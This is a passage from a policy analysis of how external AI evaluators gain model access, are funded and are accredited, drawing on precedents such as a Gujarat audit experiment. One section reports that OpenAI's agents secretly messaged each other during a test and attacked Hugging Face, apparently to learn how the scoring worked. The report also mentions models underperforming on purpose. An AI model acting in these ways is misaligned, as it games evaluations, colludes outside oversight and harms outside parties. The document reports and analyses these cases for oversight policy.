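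### Quality and oversight

Forums have improved evaluation quality most clearly when their members tested models together. In the February 2025 exercise, people checked a language model's marking of other models' answers and disagreed with it more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In July the disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model did the marking, and was generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that worked only in English would almost certainly have missed this, though a single well-funded evaluator could perhaps have hired the same translators. Meetings that produce only general principles are likely to improve quality much less.

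Government oversight depends on what officials receive, and in the documented cases forums give them useful contacts and technical knowledge but little information about unreleased models. The six developers share information about dangerous capabilities with each other, but their agreement does not give governments that information. NIST meets developers and evaluators regularly, but it does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium. Members of the international network learn more because they test models themselves, although they could have downloaded some of those models anyway.

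A government that convenes a forum could ask each developer to bring the standard contract it offers to evaluators, with the prices removed. Officials rarely see these contracts, and new evaluators could learn what terms to expect before spending money on staff. Developers could refuse, since attendance is voluntary, but the evaluators they say they want to work with would see the refusal.

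## Brokered access to AI models

A forum can show a new evaluator what a fair contract looks like, but the evaluator still has to get one from a developer that may never have heard of it. With brokered access, a public or neutral body negotiates for evaluators and gets them access to models on better terms than they could get alone. A broker in this sense does not pay evaluators or assign them to developers.

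### How a broker would work

Kalkar and colleagues have written access rules for licensed evaluators, and a broker could use most of them. The hypothetical biosecurity evaluator would first send the broker a plan. Kalkar and colleagues want such a plan to name the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion, and to be recorded before testing begins. The evaluator might ask to put its 200 questions about failed laboratory experiments to a developer's next model, six weeks before release.

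The broker would then check that the evaluator knows its subject, has no stake in the developer or a rival, and can keep an unreleased model secure. It would also check that the evaluator is asking for no more access than it needs. For example, an evaluator that only wants to test written answers has little reason to see the source code.

Next, the broker would negotiate four terms with the developer:

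- The model version. A developer may change a model a good deal in its last weeks of training, so results from an early version may not apply to the one it releases.
- The depth of access, which ranges from asking questions to examining the model's internal workings.
- The time allowed.
- Publication rights, including what the developer may redact, on what grounds and how quickly.

Kalkar and colleagues would require a developer that objects to a request to propose an alternative, and an impartial arbitrator would make a binding decision. An evaluator that still lacked evidence would report which questions it could not answer. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so a developer could not get a clean report by withholding unfavorable material.

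Finally, the broker would keep a copy of each signed contract. After a dozen contracts it would know, for instance, that a developer offering the biosecurity evaluator four days of access had given other teams six weeks. An evaluator that bargains alone can't know this, because nearly all these contracts are confidential.

### Three levels of access

A broker also needs a precise way to describe what it requests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The paper combines these into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the previous one.

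| Level | What the evaluator gets | A test that the level below does not allow | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, the model's written reasoning, a version that does not refuse requests, safety filters on or off, basic information; at least 20 working days | Ask the version that does not refuse for help with dangerous biology, before the public can use the model | "Best practice" |
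| AL2 | Further training of the model, the probabilities of its next words, the filters' responses, a detailed account of the developer's own test methods; at least 20 working days | Train the model on extra biology data to see whether a hidden ability appears | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | The model's internal activity, full internal test reports, details of the training data; more than 20 working days | Examine the internal activity for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose | "More innovative" |

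An evaluator with access below AL1 has to wait for the public release. The evaluator may then be unable to tell whether a model that gives no dangerous advice lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it.

AL2 also lets evaluators make some measurements with far fewer tries. Suppose a model gives a certain one-word answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator that can only ask questions would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer once, while one with access to the word probabilities can read the figure directly. But those probabilities can help an outsider work out the model's size and design, which developers regard as trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage this risk with tools other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier developers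 today.

The last column of the table gives Charnock and colleagues' reading of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely. A developer can meet the requirement with best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 where the decision to release depends on the results. They acknowledge that others could read the Code differently, and that their own knowledge is limited to what developers and evaluators have made public.

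"Best practice" was a generous label for AL1 when it was proposed. The Code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had each received less than a week of access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest engagements have since exceeded 20 days, including Transluce's six weeks and Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI.

The levels are also designed for testing a model's abilities, but evaluators now want to examine more than that. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version miss serious risks. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release, and the risk depends heavily on how well the company monitors it. To investigate this, an evaluator needs to see company records and talk to staff, so a broker would have to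 negotiate for more than AL3.

### What evaluators get without a broker

Embedded evaluators have some of this wider access, on terms they negotiated directly with developers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 Anthropic had given six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

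Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators. He notes, however, that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention chief executive Sam Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. An evaluator acting alone can hardly hold a company to such a promise, but a broker could at least have written it into the contract.

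Developers also decide whom to admit. Anthropic looks for evaluators that have expertise in testing frontier models, including how such tests go wrong, and that neither hold shares in the company they assess nor depend on it. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself decides who meets them. It was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

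A broker could do a good deal for an evaluator that has no relationships with AI developers, but little for one as well connected as METR. METR lists five developers that have given it access and free model use. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let it examine their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

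### METR's six days at OpenAI

Even METR gets access only on limited terms when the subject is embarrassing to the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

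METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation on 29 July, and it began that evening. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had seven questions to answer, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended.

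Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit it provided 1,196 transcripts, and METR verified that the data covered the vast majority of the relevant activity.

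The extra visits improved the report. For example, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The investigators were still short of time, and many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time.

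OpenAI also provided roughly $400,000 of free model use, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. But it could redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

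METR also discloses that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This disclosure is the best evidence so far that depending on a developer's goodwill can affect a report even when the evaluator takes no payment.

A broker might have obtained a wider scope and a narrower right to redact, but it would probably have struggled to match the speed, because METR's staff were in the building on the day they reached agreement. To help with incidents, a broker would have to settle terms with each developer and approve a few teams in advance.

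### The nearest existing brokers

Government institutes regularly negotiate access for themselves rather than for other evaluators. After its first year of testing, the UK AI Security Institute asked in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* for most of the access that Charnock and colleagues later included in AL1, plus the ability to train models further. It also wanted regular technical discussions with developers' staff and assurances such as a promise not to log its tests, because a developer could learn the questions from the logs.

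The institutes have had some success in getting access that few private evaluators could expect. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the safeguards worked and where they were known to be weak.

An institute could share its access by taking on outside evaluators as contractors. The biosecurity evaluator's staff would work on the institute's computers, under its security rules and its agreement with the developer. This would be fairly easy to arrange, but the institute would have a conflict of interest. If a developer offered ten days with a new model, the institute would have to choose between using all ten for its own tests and giving some to a newcomer.

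Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The regulator acts as a broker and does not compete with the applicants. It checks, among other things, that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work and can protect the data. The researcher must also show that the request is "necessary for, and proportionate to" the research.

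If the regulator approves the researcher, it sends the platform a formal request, which the platform must legally meet. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it does, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Kalkar and colleagues use this procedure as a precedent for their own rules.

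The procedure would suit AI evaluation well in one respect, because a platform cannot turn researchers away for earlier work it dislikes. But it covers research into the risks that platforms pose to society and was not built for testing unreleased AI models. A model may change every few days before its release, so two rounds of 15 days could use up most of the time available for a test. Requiring researchers to belong to a research organisation would also exclude commercial start-ups, however competent.

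### Whether access is what new evaluators lack

Brokering assumes that capable evaluators exist and that developers are keeping them out. This is true of some evaluators, such as Apollo Research and the UK institute, which could certainly have used more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, wants the US government to secure evaluators' access to developers, but he thinks there are too few capable evaluators. He considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research getting there and the others far from ready.

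EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Apollo Research adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers give the findings little weight.

The difference matters for the biosecurity evaluator's decision to enter. Its 20% chance of work is the chance of getting access multiplied by the chance that someone then pays for the evaluation. Suppose these are 40% and 50%. A broker that doubled the chance of access to 80% would also double the chance of work to 40%. This would raise expected income from $400,000 to $800,000, well above the expected costs of $350,000.

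But the 20% could also come from an 80% chance of access and a 25% chance of finding a client. A broker that guaranteed access would then raise only the chance of work to 25% and expected income to $500,000. If the evaluator had to spend $100,000 on the broker's security checks, it would be no better off than before.

Access is most likely to be the main obstacle for a team that has proven skills and its own funding and wants to test unreleased models. A team still learning to build tests would gain more from a grant to practise on public models.

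### Whether the broker has leverage

A broker without legal powers has to persuade developers to grant access. One set of security checks and one standard contract would save developers' staff many separate negotiations. The broker could also bargain for many evaluators at once, so that a developer that wanted METR would have to offer a biosecurity evaluator the same terms. But METR might reasonably prefer to negotiate alone, because it already has good relationships with developers and would gain little from sharing them. If the best-known evaluators stayed out, the broker would represent only those that developers can most easily refuse.

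Leicht thinks the White House could apply the pressure informally. In his view, developers are too cautious to risk ignoring the administration's wishes, especially those preparing to go public. After an incident, an official could call a chief executive and ask the company to give a particular team access. Leicht calls this situation objectionable and would prefer a law, but doubts that Congress will pass one in time.

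A phone call may well work once, but it is a poor basis for a service that a new evaluator must rely on for years. The administration has also shown little interest in making one. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official says the top companies should agree among themselves on what they want, adding that "these people are not 12-year-olds".

Official authority does not guarantee good access either. The UK institute had only a short time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for the data, the agency failed to provide it completely, credibly and on time, which impeded the audits. A broker would have the most leverage where the law already obliges developers to use outside evaluators, as the EU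 Code does for its signatories in some cases.

A broker's weak leverage over developers could also make reports less candid. An evaluator that gets access through a broker depends less on the developer's goodwill, but a broker that relies on voluntary cooperation needs that goodwill for all its evaluators. If one harsh report might lead OpenAI to stop cooperating, the broker would have a reason to ask the biosecurity evaluator to soften its findings, or to choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

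### Whether the broker chooses fairly

CAISSI would be an obvious broker in the United States because it already tests models and deals with the developers, but recent events raise doubts about its independence. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, two former officials said that officials at CAISSI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

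A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from The Information. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science policy director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months before.

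The centre is also short of money and stable leadership. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although the sponsors of the Great American AI Act put it at $15 million. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

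Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result or denied an evaluator access. But political pressure would be harder to detect in brokering than in testing, because another team can repeat a doubtful test, while a quietly rejected applicant leaves no result to check.

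Some officials already have views about who should get the evaluation work. Curi reports that some in the White House see the existing evaluators as too close to the top AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. For example, one lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to a researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended.

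A good broker would ask every applicant about conflicts of interest like that one. But a broker under political direction could apply its conflict-of-interest rule strictly to evaluators the government dislikes and loosely to a favoured contractor. To make such favouritism harder, a broker could publish its criteria, give written reasons for each refusal and let applicants appeal to someone outside the government. Its head should also have a fixed term, which would have been useful at CAISSI in April.

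### Newcomers or favourites

Even a politically independent broker would tend to favour established evaluators such as METR, because they will nearly always look like the safer choice. Developers would blame the broker if it admitted an unknown team that leaked a model's secrets, but probably nobody would notice if it turned away a good team.

Staged access would reduce the broker's risk. The biosecurity evaluator could start at AL1, using computers the broker controls to test a model with modest abilities. If it handled the material properly and reported its results clearly, it could move up to AL2 with the next model. The broker could also reserve a few places each year for organisations in their first three years. Without such rules, brokering would probably help established evaluators more than new ones. The rules could make brokering more useful to new evaluators than any forum, because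 it would give them model access, which they often lack even when they have free software and good contacts. Both predictions are based on reasoning alone.

The evidence on evaluation quality is better. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on openly available models in which testers who could examine or alter a model's internals found harmful behaviour that questioning the model had missed entirely. METR's return visits to OpenAI are a documented case of more time and data producing a better report. But it is only an inference that a broker would obtain such access, and a fairly weak one where developers can refuse.

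Government oversight should improve even if the broker wins few concessions, because officials would see the contracts, the requests that developers refused and their reasons for refusing. Kalkar and colleagues would also send the full findings, including confidential parts, to the body that supervises evaluators, and give the public a statement of the result and its limits. The procedure under the Digital Services Act shows that a regulator can act as an intermediary between researchers and companies, but the gain for AI oversight is supported only by reasoning. A broker inside CAISSI might also keep what it learned within the White House. A law could require any broker to send Congress a yearly list of who applied, whom it turned down, how many days of access each evaluator got and what each developer redacted.

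## Choosing and paying evaluators through an intermediary

A broker can get an evaluator better terms, but the evaluator still has to find someone to pay for the work. A more powerful intermediary would choose and pay the evaluator for each job, usually with money collected from developers. A developer that disliked one report could not hire a more lenient evaluator for the next.

The intermediary needs to both choose and pay the evaluator. If it paid but let developers choose, they could look for a lenient evaluator. Developers who paid an evaluator chosen by the intermediary could still influence the evaluation by withholding a fee or hinting at further work.

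### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit AI audit firms, oversee them and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay a fee, and the memo's aims include steady funding for new firms. Few other proposals treat the entry of new firms as a goal in its own right.

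The weakness of this arrangement is that joining is voluntary. A developer that expects a good report has good reason to join, but one with something to hide can stay out and hire its own evaluator. Staying out might look suspicious if most developers had joined, but there are so few frontier developers that two or three refusals would make it look normal.

The Federation of American Scientists also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so Congress should make sure they can still oversee private evaluators. This describes the problem fairly, but the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the officials who match evaluators with developers would face the same pressure that critics fear at CAISSI.

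Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a different arrangement, in which government sets safety standards and AI companies can opt in to checks by competing, licensed verifiers. Companies that opt in get "a trusted signal" and more legal clarity. But unless someone else matches companies with verifiers, a company can pick the most lenient one, as customers could among New York's licensed, competing garages.

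### A compulsory fund with five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale based on how many models they have, how much those models change and how complex the assessments are. A fund administrator would collect the fees, choose evaluators from a pool and pay them. A separate body would decide which evaluators qualify for the pool, and neither evaluators nor companies would help govern the fund.

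Suppose the administrator wants someone to test whether a new model can help with biological weapons. The hypothetical biosecurity evaluator and two rivals each submit a plan. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts of interest, first rejects any plan that falls short on expertise, staffing or security, then compares the costs of the rest. If several plans are good enough, the committee chooses by rotation or by a competition under published rules. The developer may object that the chosen evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it cannot name a replacement.

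The fund pays at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final assessment. Payment depends on whether qualified people did the work and followed the plan. The evaluator receives the same amount regardless of how harsh its findings are or how many failures it reports.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the ordinary evaluations.
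- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and for investigations after incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto this work.
- Shared methods and new entrants pays for open, time-limited grants, for example for training, reusable tests and exercises that check an evaluator's skill.
- Public reporting pays for publishing combined findings.
- Administration and oversight pays for running the fund, including appeals and financial audits.

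The third account gives new evaluators less than its name suggests. It also funds work on methods, Kalkar and colleagues do not specify its size, and it pays for preparation, not for evaluations that anyone relies on.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) had earlier suggested a simpler way to set the fee in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was then roughly $10 million to $50 million. The contribution would grow with that spending. Six such companies would contribute between $60 million and $300 million in total. If the payments were yearly, even the higher figure would be less than Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend together on evaluation.

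### The US audit regulator and the UK's skilled persons

Kalkar and colleagues model their fee on the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million, according to Ho (2026) in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. A compulsory fee raises $306.0 million, nearly all of it from public companies and the rest from brokers and dealers. A company that does not pay faces legal action.

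The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a good precedent for collecting money but not for assigning auditors. American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the fee they pay the PCAOB covers only the cost of supervising those auditors.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, called a skilled person. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. When the authority appoints the reviewer, the firm cannot choose a lenient one.

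A similar power would suit AI incidents because a government could use it without a permanent fund. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a regulator could have set the questions that METR instead had to agree on with OpenAI. Legislators would need to define in advance what kind of incident justifies a review.

Neither precedent gives an intermediary full control over both choosing and paying evaluators, and other industries rarely give one such control over private auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared ten third-party audit systems, mostly American, in areas from children's toys to nursing homes. In the six that used private auditors, the audited company chose and paid them. In the other four, the regulator chose and paid public inspectors.

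### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this measure comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 a court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the regulator.

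Low audit prices suggested that many auditors skipped the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but properly auditing a textile plant, by far the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, into a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- Random assignment. The researchers allocated certified auditors to plants by lot, and each plant had to use the one it got.
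- Central payment. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a pool raised for the study. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew this might happen.
- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

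Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants that still hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare reported with actual pollution under both systems.

| Result of the comparison | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75% to 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
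| Back-check readings of particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of any pollutant falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors mostly invented figures just below the limit, where they would attract no attention. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, when 59% actually did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

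In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The firms therefore already knew how to measure pollution, and better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, a fall of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Water pollution fell, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the average fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

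### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test the parts separately.

Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence on two of them, pay for accuracy and surprise checks. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers did not randomise when this pay began, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. Auditors working under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise check.

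They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. Checks do little if the plant can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. Even an honest auditor will cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. This argument is persuasive, so a government that copied only the random assignment could not expect the same results.

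Gujarat kept most of the reforms. Since 2015, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie, which supported the study, says the revised scheme also has academic experts recheck the auditors' work. It attributes the adoption partly to unusual political conditions: a court was monitoring pollution, and even the industries and auditors agreed that the old system had failed. India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, though Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* describes the capacity and independence of auditors as unresolved.

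### Few evaluators and few developers

A pure lottery would work badly for AI because AI evaluators specialise much more than Gujarat's auditors did. Gujarat had 42 certified audit firms in the first year, and they all measured the same pollutants by the same procedures. If only three of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members could competently test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, a draw from all twelve would pick an unqualified team three times out of four.

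The intermediary could draw only from evaluators qualified for the particular job, but conflicts of interest would shrink that group further. If three were qualified, one might recently have worked for the developer, and another might have a large contract with its rival. The third would then get the job without a draw. The intermediary would still control the payment, but it could hardly threaten to replace an evaluator that did poor work.

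Stricter conflict rules would be fairer but would worsen the shortage. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1 because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary while he is assessing the company. Central payment does not prevent such offers, and the problem is worse in AI than in Gujarat because a few developers employ so many people in the field.

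Other business with a developer can have the same effect. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did worse work for clients that were willing to buy other services from them later. Consultancies such as Accenture have many other services to sell. An intermediary could bar evaluators from other paid work for a developer for, say, two years before and after an assignment. This would be expensive for consultancies but would have little effect on most nonprofits.

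The developer could also obstruct an evaluator it had not chosen. Plants in Gujarat had to accept the auditor assigned to them, and could lose their electricity and water if they submitted no audit. An AI developer under a voluntary scheme might give an unwelcome evaluator only four days of access, through an ordinary customer account. The intermediary has to settle access terms before it assigns an evaluator, so it needs everything a broker needs and more.

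Back-checks are also harder in AI evaluation. Two teams that sample the same pipe can expect similar readings, but a second AI team needs the same version of the model, and the teams' scores may differ only because one wrote better prompts. Rerunning the first team's test files would catch invented or careless results, but not a poor choice of test. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore work for standard benchmarks, but would be nearly impossible for judgements about whether a developer could lose control of its models.

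Kalkar and colleagues would fund repeat tests from the reserve only in response to evidence or documented risk. They would also have officials review a random sample of engagements, but this mostly checks the evaluator's records and methods. A closer copy of Gujarat would set aside enough money to repeat a random sample of evaluations, even when nobody had complained.

The case that this measure improves evaluation quality is still stronger than for most of the alternatives. A randomised experiment with auditors in Gujarat measured the effect on candour, though in another field. Claims about thoroughness and validity rest on reasoning alone, and the effect on them could be negative. The Gujarat auditors had the skills but lacked a reason to use them honestly, whereas METR needed harder tasks for Claude Mythos 5, which no payment system would have provided by itself.

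### Who would get the work

An intermediary could make a new evaluator's income much more predictable. Suppose the intermediary orders two biology assessments a year, each worth $900,000 after direct costs, and four qualified evaluators take turns. The biosecurity evaluator would do one assessment every two years, earning $900,000 against $700,000 in costs ($350,000 a year). When developers chose the evaluators, it could hope for a bigger contract but had a four in five chance of earning nothing.

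Using an intermediary helps an evaluator only if it gets into the rotation. Koivula and Tlaie would require a record in red-teaming, and Kalkar and colleagues would take account of demonstrated competence and the results of earlier quality reviews. Both precautions are sensible, but they favour evaluators with a history. The Gujarat researchers assigned plants to audit firms in proportion to their number of certified teams. The same rule in AI would send most of the work to the largest consultancies.

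New AI evaluators could perhaps start with the repeat tests. The engineering colleges in Gujarat never audited these plants, so they had no clients to protect, and a new evaluator is in much the same position. A repeat test is also a fairly safe first job, because an established team has already done the same test. The repeat test would count as entry if a regulator relied on its result.

An intermediary would probably help new evaluators more than a broker would, provided the intermediary reserved some evaluations for them. This conclusion rests on reasoning alone, because the experiment used auditors who already had certificates and the researchers did not study whether new firms entered.

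### Cost, lost expertise and capture

Developers may object that they would be paying a tax. The head of the US securities regulator has said that the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). Administration is also expensive. Thomson Reuters reports that the PCAOB expects to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, and they only supervise auditors.

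One reply is that somebody has to pay, and developers create the risk and profit from it. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. The Gujarat researchers also tentatively estimated that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner water and air. Their estimate relies on strong assumptions, and nobody can yet make a similar one for AI. The cost is easier to justify for frontier developers than for small companies, which is the reason for a sliding scale.

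The objection about expertise is more serious. An evaluator that returns to the same developer learns how its systems work and where to look, and that knowledge is lost when evaluators change often. But Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, in which inspectors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. For a frontier developer, two or three years would be reasonable, with a new evaluator joining before the old one leaves. The evaluator would lose some independence as it got to know the developer, but the developer would still have no say in who came next.

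Whoever controls the fund could also use it to control evaluators, and developers might do so if their contributions are voluntary. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the removal of posts. But the board still depends on Meta for later payments. An AI fund with six equal contributors would lose a sixth of its income if one of them withdrew in protest.

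Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding and an independent nonprofit to manage it, which would also reduce the antitrust problem of competitors pooling funds. Their precedent was the AI Safety Fund, but the Forum has since taken over that fund from its outside manager. An independent manager offers little protection if the contributors later take over its role.

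A compulsory fee removes the developers' threat to leave but gives politicians more influence. Radical Compliance's *DC Dithers Over PCAOB, State AI Laws* (2025) reports that the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the securities regulator. The plan failed because the Senate's rules would have required 60 votes for it. The securities regulator then approved a 2026 budget for the PCAOB that was 9.4% smaller than its 2025 budget. A fund for AI evaluation would have powerful opponents from the start, so the law creating it should fix the fee formula and let the fund hold at least a year or two of reserves.

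### What the government would learn

If an intermediary assigns evaluators to developers, a government can compare evaluators' reports, which it can rarely do now. Today a mild report may mean that the model is safe or that the evaluator is lenient. If one evaluator reported fewer problems than others at every developer it was assigned to, officials would have a good reason to check its work. With so few evaluators and developers, such a pattern might take years to emerge.

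Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the findings to both the company and the body that supervises evaluators, and to a regulator or court where necessary. Gujarat's regulator already received every audit under the old system, but it considered the figures so unreliable that its reviews were mostly a formality. The experiment made these reports reliable enough to use. The benefit to government oversight has therefore been measured in another field, but only for a regulator that already had a legal right to the reports.

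That regulator could also punish the plants. It issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The plants most likely to face those penalties were the ones that reduced their pollution.

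## Accreditation of evaluators

In accreditation, an authorised body examines an evaluator and formally recognises it as competent and impartial for a stated kind of work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Developers, insurers and regulators can then rely on an unfamiliar evaluator without checking its staff and methods themselves. Intermediaries that assign only qualified evaluators also need someone to decide beforehand who is qualified.

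### Accreditation and its neighbours

People often use "accredited", "certified", "registered" and "licensed" interchangeably, but they have different effects on who can enter the field. Suppose the hypothetical biosecurity evaluator has been testing a new model:

- Product certification is about the model. Someone checks it against a standard and certifies that it passed.
- Personal certification is about one of the evaluator's biologists, who passes an exam and keeps the certificate when she changes jobs.
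- Registration puts the evaluator's name on an official list. The registrar may check little more than whether the form is complete.
- Accreditation is about the evaluator's competence and impartiality as an organisation. An evaluator without it can still work, but has to win clients' trust some other way.
- A licence is permission. An evaluator without one may not do the work at all.

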